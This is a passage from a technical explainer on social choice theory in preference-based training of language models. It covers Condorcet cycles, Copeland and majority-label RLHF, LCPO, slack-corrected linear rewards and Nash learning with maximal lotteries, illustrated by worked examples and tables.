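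Cycles may be much more common when the voters are criteria instead of people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measurements of language models, such as accuracy, running time and output length, as voters that rank the models. It reports at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Cycles are easy to find with this method because it searches every set of three measurements out of six and counts a subject if any set produces a cycle among any three models. Even so, the result suggests that cycles could be a problem for constitutional training. Principles such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity measure different things, so there is less reason to expect similar rankings from them than from a crowd of people.

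## Training on the majority's label for each comparison

Developers have used RLHF to build successful chatbots, even though standard training can pass over a majority winner. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF works well because each pair of responses usually has a single yes-or-no label in practice. Violations such as the one in the colour example arise when training uses vote shares instead, such as 60% for blue over red. With yes-or-no labels, reward training ranks a Condorcet winner first if the labels contain one. When several annotators judge the same pair, a developer can get the same effect by replacing their votes with the majority's choice.

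### From yes-or-no labels to the Copeland rule

Bradley-Terry training with free scores matches each response's total predicted wins to its total recorded wins. With vote shares, the recorded totals are proportional to Borda scores. With one yes-or-no label per pair, each comparison counts as a full win or a full loss, so the condition becomes

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = w(a), summing over all b other than a,

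where w(a) is the number of responses that a beats. By the same argument as for Borda scores, a response with more wins gets a higher reward. Ranking responses by their head-to-head wins is the Copeland rule.

Xiao and colleagues prove two theorems from this. The first assumes that exactly one annotator judges each pair, though different annotators may judge different pairs. Reward training then satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, with that one annotator counting as the "majority" on each pair. It can still violate Pareto efficiency. If the labels rank A above B, B above C and C above A, the three responses get equal scores, although the only person who compared A with B preferred A.

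The second theorem assumes that every annotator ranks all the responses and that the developer trains on the majority's choice for each pair. This method, which the paper calls Copeland RLHF, then satisfies Pareto efficiency, majority consistency, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

The published proof has a gap because it assumes that the best scores are finite. A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so its predicted chances of winning would all have to equal 100%. No finite scores can achieve this, so training would raise the winner's score without limit. A small penalty on large scores solves this problem without changing the order, because it adds λ·r(a) to the left-hand side of the condition, and that side still increases with r(a).

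In the colour example, the majority's labels put blue above red, blue above green and red above green. Blue has two wins, red has one and green has none, so blue gets the highest reward. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared rewards, the rewards are 1.76 for blue, 0 for red and −1.76 for green.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first colour | Prediction after training on majority labels |
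|---|---|---|
| Blue over red | 60% | 85% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 97% |
| Red over green | 100% | 85% |

The order now matches every majority, but the predictions no longer indicate how many annotators agree. The model assigns its highest probability to blue over green, which only 60% of annotators support.

Majority labels also make the winner depend less on how often each response is sampled. Under ordinary training, red overtook blue once green made up more than 20% of the sampled responses. With majority labels, blue's weighted score exceeds red's by ½ · μ(blue) + ½ · μ(red), where μ(a) is the probability of sampling a. This difference is positive however often green appears.

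### Pareto efficiency and IIA under Copeland

Copeland is Pareto efficient because if everyone prefers response A to response B, then A beats B and every response that B beats, so A ranks higher. A reward model is guaranteed to be Pareto efficient only if its scores can vary freely. Ge and colleagues showed that linear reward models can violate Pareto efficiency even when trained on majority labels.

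Xiao and colleagues allow the developer to break ties arbitrarily, but this can violate Pareto efficiency. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses A-B-C-D and another ranks them C-D-A-B. Both prefer A to B, but they disagree on whether A and B are better than C and D, which produces four ties. If the developer breaks these ties in favour of B and against A, B has two wins and A only one. Counting each tie as half a win for each response avoids the problem.

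Copeland still violates IIA. Take the three annotators in the cycle and add D, a paraphrase of C that everyone ranks just below it.

| Annotator | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, C, D, A |
| 3 | C, D, A, B |

B beats C and D, while A beats only B, so Copeland ranks B above A. If the developer removes C and D, A ranks above B, because two of the three annotators prefer A. This violates the menu version. Copeland also violates Arrow's version. If annotator 3 moves A to first place, A beats all three rivals and overtakes B, although no annotator has changed their order of A and B.

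The example depends on a cycle in the majority preferences. When they form a ranking, as in the colour example, Copeland returns that ranking, and removing a response does not change the order of the others.

### One label is a poor guide to the population

The first theorem guarantees that the reward follows the recorded labels, but those labels may not reflect what most people prefer. Suppose 60% of the population prefers a response to each of three rivals. If a different randomly chosen person judges each pair, the response wins all three of its comparisons with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. It must win all three to rank first alone, because the four responses share six wins, and if it won only two, one of the others would have at least two. With eight such rivals, the chance of winning every comparison falls below 2%.

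With single labels, red comes first more often than blue, the majority winner, in the colour example. Red always beats green, so it wins both of its comparisons whenever it beats blue, which happens 40% of the time. Blue has a 60% chance of winning each of its two comparisons, so it wins both 36% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three colours tie. The first theorem still holds in all these cases.

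If only one person ranks the responses to a prompt, the labels cannot contain a cycle, and training with free scores reproduces that person's ranking. The method then satisfies the theorem by copying one annotator. That annotator would prefer blue 60% of the time and red 40% of the time. Xiao and colleagues cite Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), who gave annotators four to nine responses to rank for each prompt.

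Using the majority label from a small panel reduces this randomness but does not remove it. The table again covers the case where 60% of a large population prefers a response to each of three rivals and the developer draws a separate panel for each pair.

| Annotators per pair | Chance that the majority's label favours the response | Chance that it wins all three comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 22% |
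| 3 | 65% | 27% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 61% |
| 101 | 98% | 94% |

Xiao and colleagues call the consistency of ordinary RLHF "largely incidental" because it results from the cost of hiring more than one annotator per pair. They also say their modified method needs significantly more annotators and data.

### What happens when the reward model generalises

A reward model scores responses to many prompts, and training it on one prompt affects its scores for others. Suppose a developer asks for a favourite colour in 1,000 different wordings and collects only one label per pair for each wording, so the assumption of the first theorem holds. A reward model that treats all the wordings alike still gives each colour the same score for all of them. About 600 labels put blue above red and about 400 put red above blue, so the total loss is almost the same as if the developer had used vote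 shares for one prompt. Training therefore ranks the colours by Borda score again, and red comes first.

In the Gemma experiment, too, each label came from a single annotator, but every pair of colours appeared hundreds of times and the model learned to answer "red". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes more generally that the training objective averages over annotators and contexts. Single labels therefore protect a Condorcet winner only if the model learns each prompt separately, and such a model would be of little use on new prompts.

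Averaging agrees better with the majority when it uses majority labels, if the panels are large enough. In the colour example, suppose a share q of the panels prefers blue to red, and the same share prefers blue to green. Blue's average number of wins is 2q, while red's is 1 + (1 − q), so blue comes first only if q is more than two thirds. Panels of three choose blue 65% of the time, which still leaves red first. Panels of five choose it 68% of the time, which is just enough to put blue first. If opinions were closer to 50–50, the panels would have to be larger.

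*Differential Voting* (2026) designs training losses that imitate different voting rules. Its guarantees apply only to the population's true preferences and to rankings that the reward model can express. Any guarantee that Copeland training reflects what most people want needs the same qualifications.

These limits weaken the claim that the first theorem explains RLHF's success. A simpler explanation is that annotators often agree. If nearly everyone prefers the same responses, Borda and Copeland give almost the same ranking, so it hardly matters which one training follows.

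### How common majority labels are

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments reduce annotators' judgements to the majority's choice before training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, also call this standard practice when there are several annotators. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) lists majority or plurality voting, sometimes with more weight for reliable annotators, as a standard way to combine labels. But many datasets have no votes to combine. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) report in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public preference datasets contain either one annotator's judgement or a single consensus label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in some open datasets, each annotator rates different responses, so their disagreement can't be measured.

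A consensus label may not be a majority vote either. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators judged each pair on a graded scale. The researchers averaged the three scores that agreed most and rounded the result. They excluded a pair from training if those three scores differed by more than two points. Xiao and colleagues' theorems require a label for every pair, so discarding contested pairs can make the guarantee fail. In the colour example, a filter that removed both of the 60–40 comparisons would leave only red over green, and training could not rank blue.

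Annotators disagree often enough that the method of combining their labels matters. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, and in 24% of those in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. From a manual analysis, they attributed most of the disagreement to factors such as length, format and unclear prompts rather than to mistakes.

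The majority's label also depends on whom the developer hires. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared MultiPref's two crowdworkers with its two experts for each pair. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The two experts disagreed with each other on about half of all pairs in the dataset, so a two-person "majority" often depends on how the developer breaks ties. Across the tie-breaking rules Jha tried, the groups chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs.

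### What the size of a majority adds

A majority label is the same whether the majority is 51% or 99%. Suppose that, of 100 annotators, 50 rank the responses A-B-C, one ranks them A-C-B and 49 rank them B-C-A. A beats B and C by 51 to 49 each, and B beats C by 99 to 1. Copeland puts A first. If two of the annotators who rank A-B-C switch to B-C-A, A loses both comparisons and drops from first place to last. Borda ranks the responses B-A-C both before and after the switch.

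Here A starts as a majority winner, so any majority-consistent rule must put it first. Copeland also ignores margins when majority consistency doesn't settle the choice. Suppose 40 annotators rank the responses A-B-C, 40 rank them C-A-B and 20 rank them B-C-A. The majority preferences form a cycle in which each response has one win, so Copeland gives all three the same score. But 80% of annotators prefer A to B, while the other two majorities are only 60%. A rule that used the margins could place A above B.

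Many researchers who study annotation recommend keeping this information. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that a classifier should learn the full distribution of annotators' labels, because disagreement often reflects real differences in how people see a case. For a reward model, this advice conflicts with majority consistency, because training on vote shares brings back the Borda ranking.

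*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) provides some evidence that using majority labels discards useful information. Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers, then used DPO to train seven language models on the toxicity ratings. Each answer had about three ratings on a five-point scale.

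| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full agreement | 0.039 |

The majority's rating did little better than one person's. Keeping every rating also gives the model more training examples, but this probably does not explain most of the advantage of keeping them, since averaging did nearly as well with one rating per answer. The experiment tests Copeland training only indirectly, because people rated single answers instead of choosing between two, and three people using a five-point scale may produce no majority. Lower toxicity is also a different goal from following what most people prefer. Xiao and colleagues propose a further property, group preference matching, for developers who want the model's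 answers to reflect minority preferences as well.

Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training some Bradley-Terry reward models on majority labels and others on every annotator's label. On MultiPref pairs where annotators largely agreed, models trained on majority labels gave their preferred response an average 79% chance of being chosen, compared with 67% for models trained on all labels. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 75% and 72%. Majority labels made the models more confident but no less accurate at predicting individual annotators' choices. Accuracy was 66.3% with majority labels and 64.8% with all labels on MultiPref, and 68.3% and 67.8% on HelpSteer2. Neither kind of training produced smaller score gaps on contested pairs than on agreed ones, so training on every label was not enough for the reward model to learn where people disagree.

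## Reward models built to respect majorities and unanimity

In an ordinary election, the Copeland rule ignores the sizes of the majorities and still respects every unanimous preference. But Ge and colleagues prove that any method that chooses the weights of a linear reward using only the winner of each majority vote must sometimes reverse a preference that all the annotators share.

### Four profiles with the same majority results

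The published proof uses nine responses, but five are enough. Suppose there are four features, and responses A, B, C and D each have the value 1 on a different feature and 0 on the rest. A fifth response, M, has 0.25 on all four. M's reward is then the average of the other four, so unless there are ties, at least one of them must score above M.

Each of five annotators has a favourite among A, B, C and D, ranks M second and ranks the other three alphabetically. Such a ranking is linear, since, for example, weights of 10 on the favourite's feature and 3, 2 and 1 on the others give M a score of 4. The table shows how many annotators rank each response first in four profiles.

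| Profile | A first | B first | C first | D first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The majority results are the same in all four profiles: each response beats every response after it in the order M, A, B, C, D. A method that uses only these results must return the same ranking for all four profiles, and that ranking places some response above M. If it places A above M, it contradicts profile 1, where everyone prefers M to A. If it places B, C or D above M, it contradicts a unanimous preference in profile 2, 3 or 4, respectively.

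In an ordinary election, the rule could return M, A, B, C, D, which agrees with every majority and therefore with every unanimous preference. The features rule out this ranking. Every alternative overrides at least one majority, and the majority results don't show which majorities are unanimous. (Ge and colleagues write that the majority preferences in their proof form a consistent ranking. Their nine-response example actually contains a cycle, but the five-response version shows that the proof doesn't need one.)

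The theorem applies to linear rewards trained on majority labels. Ge and colleagues also show that such training satisfies pairwise majority consistency. If the features allow a ranking that agrees with every majority, scaling up the weights that produce it brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, while any other ranking contradicts at least one label. To also guarantee Pareto efficiency, a method needs information about which preferences are unanimous.

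### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that uses this information, which they call Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO). It builds a ranking from the top:

1. Count how many other responses each response beats by a majority (its Copeland score), and list the pairs on which all annotators agree.
2. For first place, try the responses in order of Copeland score. Accept the first one that some linear reward can rank first while ordering every unanimous pair correctly.
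3. Keep that response in first place and fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on.

Each test is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. The task is to find weights that give r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 for every pair whose order is already settled. The 1 only rules out ties, since multiplying any weights that order the pairs correctly by a large enough number makes every gap at least 1.

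In profile 1, the Copeland scores are 4 for M, 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D, and the only unanimous preference is for M over A. M fails the test for first place because its reward is an average, and A fails because M has to be above it. B passes. The others then pass in order of their Copeland scores, so the result is B, M, A, C, D, which is also the ranking of two of the annotators. In the other three profiles, at least one annotator prefers A to M, so A passes the test for first place and the result is A, M, B, C, D.

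Ge and colleagues prove that LCPO has four properties:

- Pareto efficiency. The tests reject every ranking that reverses a unanimous preference.
- Pairwise majority consistency. If a linear reward can produce the ranking that agrees with every majority, each response in that ranking passes its test.
- Majority consistency. A majority winner has the highest Copeland score. It also passes the test for first place, because the annotators who rank it first have linear rankings that respect every unanimous preference.
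- Winner monotonicity. If an annotator moves the first-placed response up, it stays first.

LCPO is not Condorcet-consistent. M is the Condorcet winner in all four profiles, but no linear reward can rank it first. LCPO can also produce the same ranking for two separate groups of annotators but a different one for the combined group. The ordinary Copeland rule has the same flaw.

A more serious weakness is that a single dissenter can remove the protection for a unanimous preference. If profile 1 is scaled up to 1,000 annotators, of whom 400 rank B first, 400 rank C first and 200 rank D first, LCPO still returns B, M, A, C, D. But if one of C's supporters instead ranks A first, M second and the rest in alphabetical order, A passes the test for first place and the result becomes A, M, B, C, D. The rule then ranks A above M, although 999 of the 1,000 annotators prefer M to A.

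Ge and colleagues also study a linear version of the Kemeny rule, which would avoid this. It returns the linear ranking with the fewest disagreements with annotators, counted over all pairs. Here it would keep B, M, A, C, D, because overriding two majorities of 600 to 400 creates fewer disagreements than overriding 999 people. But Ge and colleagues show that the rule can violate both Pareto efficiency and majority consistency in other cases, and their only algorithm for it takes exponential time.

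### The assumption that every annotator is linear

LCPO's guarantees depend on each annotator's ranking coming from a linear reward function, which can differ between annotators. If so, at least one linear ranking respects every unanimous preference, because each annotator's own ranking does.

This assumption is strong. With two features, each pair of responses changes order at only two directions of the weight vector, so at most 90 of the 3.6 million possible rankings of ten responses are linear. Suppose the only feature is length, and everyone prefers a medium answer to both a short one and a long one. No linear reward respects these preferences, so LCPO cannot even choose a response to rank first. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that a developer cannot check the assumption without collecting complete rankings.

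Since annotators compare only a few responses each, Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the majority and unanimous preferences from a sample, but unanimity is hard to establish this way. A preference that 80% of the population holds will look unanimous in a panel of five about 33% of the time. They also suggest fitting a set of weights to each annotator's comparisons and using the ranking those weights imply. This guarantees linear rankings, but it replaces any nonlinear preferences the annotators had.

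### Allowing each response a correction

Nasipuri and colleagues do without the assumption. They add to each response's linear reward a separate correction ε(a), which the paper calls slack:

r(a) = θ₁·x₁(a) + … + θₖ·xₖ(a) + ε(a).

Their basic linear program chooses the weights and corrections together. It minimizes the total size of the corrections, subject to r(a) ≥ r(b) + η for every pair in which a should rank above b. The margin η is a small positive number that rules out ties. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, which fixes the scale of the rewards.

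The pairs include every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as the method can keep without a cycle. To break cycles, the method orders the responses by how many others beat them, fewest first, and drops each majority preference that contradicts this order. In the three-annotator cycle, each response loses once, so all three tie. Breaking the tie alphabetically gives the order A, B, C, and the method drops only the preference for C over A.

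This procedure never drops a unanimous preference, because if everyone prefers a to b, b has more defeats than a. The Copeland rule is Pareto efficient for the same reason. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it comes first and keeps all its pairs. The corrected rewards therefore satisfy Pareto efficiency, pairwise majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency, whatever the features and rankings are. The method needs only one linear program, whereas LCPO could need about two million for 2,000 responses.

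For profile 1 with a margin of 0.1, one optimal solution is the following.

| Response | Linear part | Correction | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The corrected rewards agree with every majority and rank M first, which no linear reward can do. Nasipuri and colleagues treat the total correction as a measure of how far the preferences are from what a linear reward can express. Its absolute size means little, however, because it depends on the margin. In this example it is always 2.5 times the margin, so a developer could make it as small as desired by choosing a smaller margin, without changing the preferences. If the margin is too large, even preferences that a linear reward could express can need a correction.

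### Penalising errors in the linear part

New responses have no correction, so only the linear part can score them. In the example, the linear part puts M below both A and B, and everyone prefers M to A. A second program therefore adds a penalty to the objective. For each pair, it measures how far the linear part falls short of the required margin, adds up these shortfalls and multiplies the sum by a number λ. (Counting the wrongly ordered pairs directly would be more exact, but the resulting problem is too hard to solve efficiently for large datasets.)

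This penalty does not help in profile 1. The linear part in the table already has the smallest possible total shortfall, so the program returns the same solution for every λ and still scores A above M. The program gives a shortfall on a unanimous pair no more weight than the same shortfall on a pair that splits the annotators three to two. Standard linear Bradley-Terry training also scores M below A, as well as below B and C.

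LCPO, by contrast, respects the preference for M over A. Nasipuri and colleagues say that "we lose nothing" by using their basic program where LCPO applies, but this is true only for the corrected rewards. A developer who cares most about unanimity could require the linear part to order every unanimous pair correctly whenever that is possible.

### The test on 500 elections

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both programs and linear Bradley-Terry training on 500 Habermas Machine elections. They judged each method only by its linear part. The table shows the share of pairs that each method put in the wrong order.

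| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Basic program | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Program with penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

These percentages leave out the majority preferences that the method dropped to break cycles. The paper reports the improvement from 17.51% to 1.39% as a 16.12% reduction, but the error rate fell by 16.12 percentage points, or about 92%.

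The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to Bradley-Terry. The researchers stopped its optimiser after at most 100 iterations, so some of its errors could be due to incomplete training.

A bigger problem is that these are the same pairs the researchers used to fit the reward. Three comparisons between neighbouring statements determine a ranking of four, so about 1,500 comparisons determine all 500 rankings. A reward with 768 weights has a lot of freedom to fit them. It could order these statements almost perfectly by using accidental features of their wording, and still do much worse on new ones.

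The results with fewer features give some reason to suspect this. Nasipuri and colleagues compressed the 768 features into smaller sets and repeated the test on 500 elections.

| Features | All pairs: Bradley-Terry | All pairs: program with penalty | Unanimous pairs: Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs: program with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.7% | 23.5% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 250 | 23.9% | 20.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
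| 500 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 768 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

With 150 features, the program's overall advantage is only about two percentage points. The advantage grows as the reward gets more freedom to fit the data. This could be partly because the reward is memorising these particular rankings, or because the extra features contain real information about what people like. These figures can't distinguish the two explanations, but fitting the reward on 400 elections and testing it on the other 100 would help.

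With 150 to 500 features, Bradley-Terry also reversed fewer unanimous preferences than either program. This is probably because its loss counts every annotator, so a five-to-nothing preference influences the weights much more than a three-to-two one. The programs require the same margin for both, so when the features cannot satisfy every pair, the programs follow narrow majorities better than Bradley-Terry does but unanimous ones worse.

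### What the guarantees cover

Because new responses have no correction, even a paraphrase can get a very different score from the original. In profile 1, M has a corrected reward of 0.40, which puts it above A and B. A paraphrase of M with the same features would get only the linear part, 0.15, and rank below both. The four properties that Nasipuri and colleagues prove apply only to responses that have corrections.

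LCPO gives every response a linear reward, but its guarantees also cover only the responses in the data. In profile 1, the weights (0, 10, −2, −4) produce LCPO's ranking B, M, A, C, D and pass every test. Suppose the language model then produces a response with twice D's value on the fourth feature. The reward model scores this response at −8 and D at −4. But if the annotators' weights are the 10, 3, 2 and 1 described earlier, all five prefer the new response to D, because they all give the fourth feature a positive weight. The weights (3, 10, 2, 1) of an annotator who ranks B first produce the same ranking of the original five responses and score the new one above D, but LCPO does not specify which of these sets to use.

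Hollender and Kraiczy therefore define a stronger form of Pareto efficiency that covers every possible pair of feature lists, not only the pairs in the data. If there is a change in the features that every annotator would welcome, a linear reward meets this definition exactly when its weights are a weighted sum of the annotators' weights, with no negative multipliers and at least one positive one. A developer who knew the annotators' weights could average them. But rankings of a few responses are consistent with many possible weights for each annotator, so extending the guarantee to new responses requires more comparisons or further assumptions about what the annotators value.

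## Nash learning and maximal lotteries: choosing responses at random with set probabilities

No reward model can agree with every majority when the majority preferences form a cycle. But a language model samples its words at random, so it can give different responses to the same prompt. Developers can therefore use a voting rule that assigns probabilities to responses instead of ranking them. The most studied such rule in alignment research is the *maximal lottery*, which Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984.

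### A game with majority margins as payoffs

A maximal lottery can be defined through a game in which two players each choose a lottery over the responses. One response is drawn from each lottery, and each player's payoff is the majority margin of their response over the other player's. A maximal lottery is one that no opponent can beat on average. If both players choose it, neither can gain by switching, so their choices form a *Nash equilibrium*. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists, and a linear program can find one.

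Suppose nine annotators rank three responses.

| Annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

A beats B by 5 to 4, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 7 to 2. The margins are therefore 1, 3 and 5, and they form a cycle. Choosing any one response for certain would lose to the response that beats it. In a cycle of three, the maximal lottery has to tie with each response. If a, b and c are the probabilities, this gives three equations:

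against A: −b + 5c = 0

against B: a − 3c = 0

against C: −5a + 3b = 0

The probabilities must add up to one, so the solution is 1/3 for A, 5/9 for B and 1/9 for C.

| Response | Share of first places | Borda score | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 0.39 | 33% |
| B | 44% | 0.56 | 56% |
| C | 33% | 0.56 | 11% |

Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A beats B only narrowly, so C gets the lowest probability, even though it has more first places than A and the same Borda score as B. The lottery is therefore not a form of proportional representation. If C came up more often, an opponent could gain an advantage by always playing B.

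This can mean that a response becomes less likely to be chosen when it gains support, and that annotators benefit from misreporting their rankings. Suppose two more annotators join, one with the ranking A-B-C and the other with C-B-A. They cancel out on every pair, so the lottery stays the same. If the second annotator instead claims to rank the responses C-A-B, A's margin over B rises to 3 and the probabilities of A, B and C become 3/11, 5/11 and 3/11. A's probability falls from 33% to 27% despite its extra support, while that of C, the annotator's favourite, rises from 11% to 27%.

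A Condorcet winner gets probability one. If a lottery gave some probability to anything else, an opponent could come out ahead on average by always playing the Condorcet winner. The rule is therefore Condorcet-consistent and majority-consistent. Liu and colleagues prove the converse in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, showing that without ties, the equilibrium is a single response only if that response is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise, at least three responses share the probability, and all of them belong to the Smith set. Some members of that set may get zero probability. In one of their examples with four responses, the equilibrium gives three of them a third each and the fourth zero, although the fourth beats one of the others by two to one.

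### Training a language model to play the game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (NLHF; Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) turned this game into a training method. The developer first trains a preference model, which takes a pair of responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. The language model then learns to produce responses that, according to the preference model, beat those of the strongest possible opponent. The payoff is now a chance of winning instead of a margin, but this only changes the scale. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, for a given prompt, the solution is the maximal lottery. This holds even if some annotators like two responses equally, as long as they choose between them at random.

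The method requires a preference model that can represent cycles. With a Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest score would beat every other, and the equilibrium would be the same response that RLHF selects.

In the original text-summarisation experiments, the preference model's accuracy on held-out comparisons peaked at about 78%, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. This small difference suggests that single scores captured most of what either model could predict in this task. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of training methods, reports a clear advantage for one NLHF model, whose summaries won 59.8% of comparisons with those of an RLHF model. Neither result shows whether the annotators' preferences contained cycles.

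### What the penalty for drifting changes

As in RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues explain that the modified game has exactly one equilibrium. In it, the probability of a response y is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(W(y)/τ),

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, W(y) is its chance of beating a response from the trained model, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the RLHF formula with a win rate in place of the reward and 1/τ in place of β.

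With a penalty, even a majority winner gets less than probability one. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response a to response b, and the starting model gives a with probability 1%. Training multiplies the odds of a by exp(0.1/τ). The trained model then gives a with probability 99.6% if τ is 0.01, but only 2.7% if τ is 0.1.

The penalty also distorts the probabilities in a cycle. If the three responses in the nine-annotator example start out equally likely and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium is 22% for A, 50% for B and 28% for C, so C becomes more likely than A. Majority consistency and the other properties of maximal lotteries therefore hold exactly only when there is no penalty, and hold approximately when the penalty is small.

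### Self-play and its recent versions

Because the game is the same for both players, a developer can train a model against its own responses instead of training a separate opponent. Self-play methods such as SPO use this approach.

Suppose a model starts by giving the three responses in the nine-annotator example equal probability. Counting a comparison with itself as half a win, A wins 43% of its comparisons with the model's responses, while B and C each win 54%. Training therefore makes A rarer. C wins most often against A, so C's win rate falls and B pulls ahead. Once B is common, A does well again because it beats B. The probabilities can keep circling the equilibrium without converging. The usual guarantee is that their average over all rounds approaches the maximal lottery. To use that average directly, a developer would have to save a copy of the model from every round and pick one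 at random for each answer.

Newer research tries to make the latest model converge by itself. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) studies an "optimistic" update, which anticipates the opponent's next move from its recent ones. After an initial phase, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per round, without a drift penalty. But the proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability. This condition fails if annotators unanimously prefer any response to another, because the worse one then gets zero probability in every equilibrium.

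*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) studies how to choose new comparisons to collect during training. Its method, ENPO, directs exploration towards responses that could beat the current model. It doesn't need a full preference model in each round or a separate procedure for solving the two-player game.

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently tested the practical version of another method, Direct Nash Optimization. In each of three rounds, the language model wrote five responses per prompt. GPT-4o rated these responses and one of its own from 0 to 6, and DPO then trained the model on pairs with clearly different ratings. The win rates below are against GPT-4o and adjusted for length.

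| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Average length before | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 45.3% | 2,237 characters | 3,786 characters |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8% | 18.4% | 1,375 characters | 7,506 characters |

These gains are large; DPO on a fixed dataset reached only 37.0% and 7.1%. However, GPT-4o was also the judge, so the models may partly have learned its particular preferences. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration once, in 2024, and caution that the theory's guarantees do not apply to the practical version.

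The experiment also provides little evidence about maximal lotteries. GPT-4o gave each response a single score, so the pairs for a prompt could never form a cycle. It was also the only annotator, so there was no disagreement between people to resolve. Removing GPT-4o's own answers from training lowered the win rate by at least six points in a separate set of runs, whereas varying the number of self-generated responses from one to seven changed it by at most 2.1 points. Learning from a stronger model may therefore explain much of the improvement.

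### The Gemma experiment with a cycle

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a cycle by repeating their experiment with Gemma 2 2B and three equally large groups of simulated annotators. The groups ranked the colours red-blue-green, green-red-blue and blue-green-red, respectively. The maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SPO | Each colour about 33% of the time |
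| RLHF with PPO | Green, with probability close to 1 |

The three colours have equal Borda scores, so RLHF favoured green only because of small random differences in the data or the training. Another run could have favoured red or blue.

SPO's result matches the theory, but this is an easy test. The researchers had increased SPO's entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability evenly, and had again mixed evenly drawn colours into each batch. Both push the model towards giving each colour a third of the probability, which is the right answer here. The bonus can't have been overwhelming, because SPO gave blue nearly all the probability when blue was the majority winner. In a balanced cycle, though, no colour has an advantage when all three are equally likely, so even a weak bonus could keep the model at an even split. The nine-annotator example would be a better test, because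 a model would have to learn probabilities of 33%, 56% and 11%.

### What Brandl and Brandt prove

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries partly because maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions. This result comes from *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017), and it depends on both how annotators compare responses and how they compare lotteries.

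Brandl and Brandt assume that preferences over lotteries are continuous (tiny changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference), convex (mixing lotteries preserves preferences) and symmetric in a technical sense. They allow annotators to rank the individual responses in any order. They prove that, with at least five responses, a rule that treats all annotators equally can satisfy both Pareto efficiency and IIA only if every annotator compares lotteries in one particular way. An annotator must prefer lottery p to lottery q exactly when a response drawn from p is more likely to rank above one drawn from q than below it.

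For these preferences, only one rule meets the conditions. It compares two lotteries by their expected majority margin, so the lotteries it ranks highest are the maximal lotteries. The rule avoids Arrow's impossibility because the collective preference can be cyclic. Majority voting on each pair of responses also allows cycles, which can leave no best response, but there is always at least one lottery that no other lottery beats.

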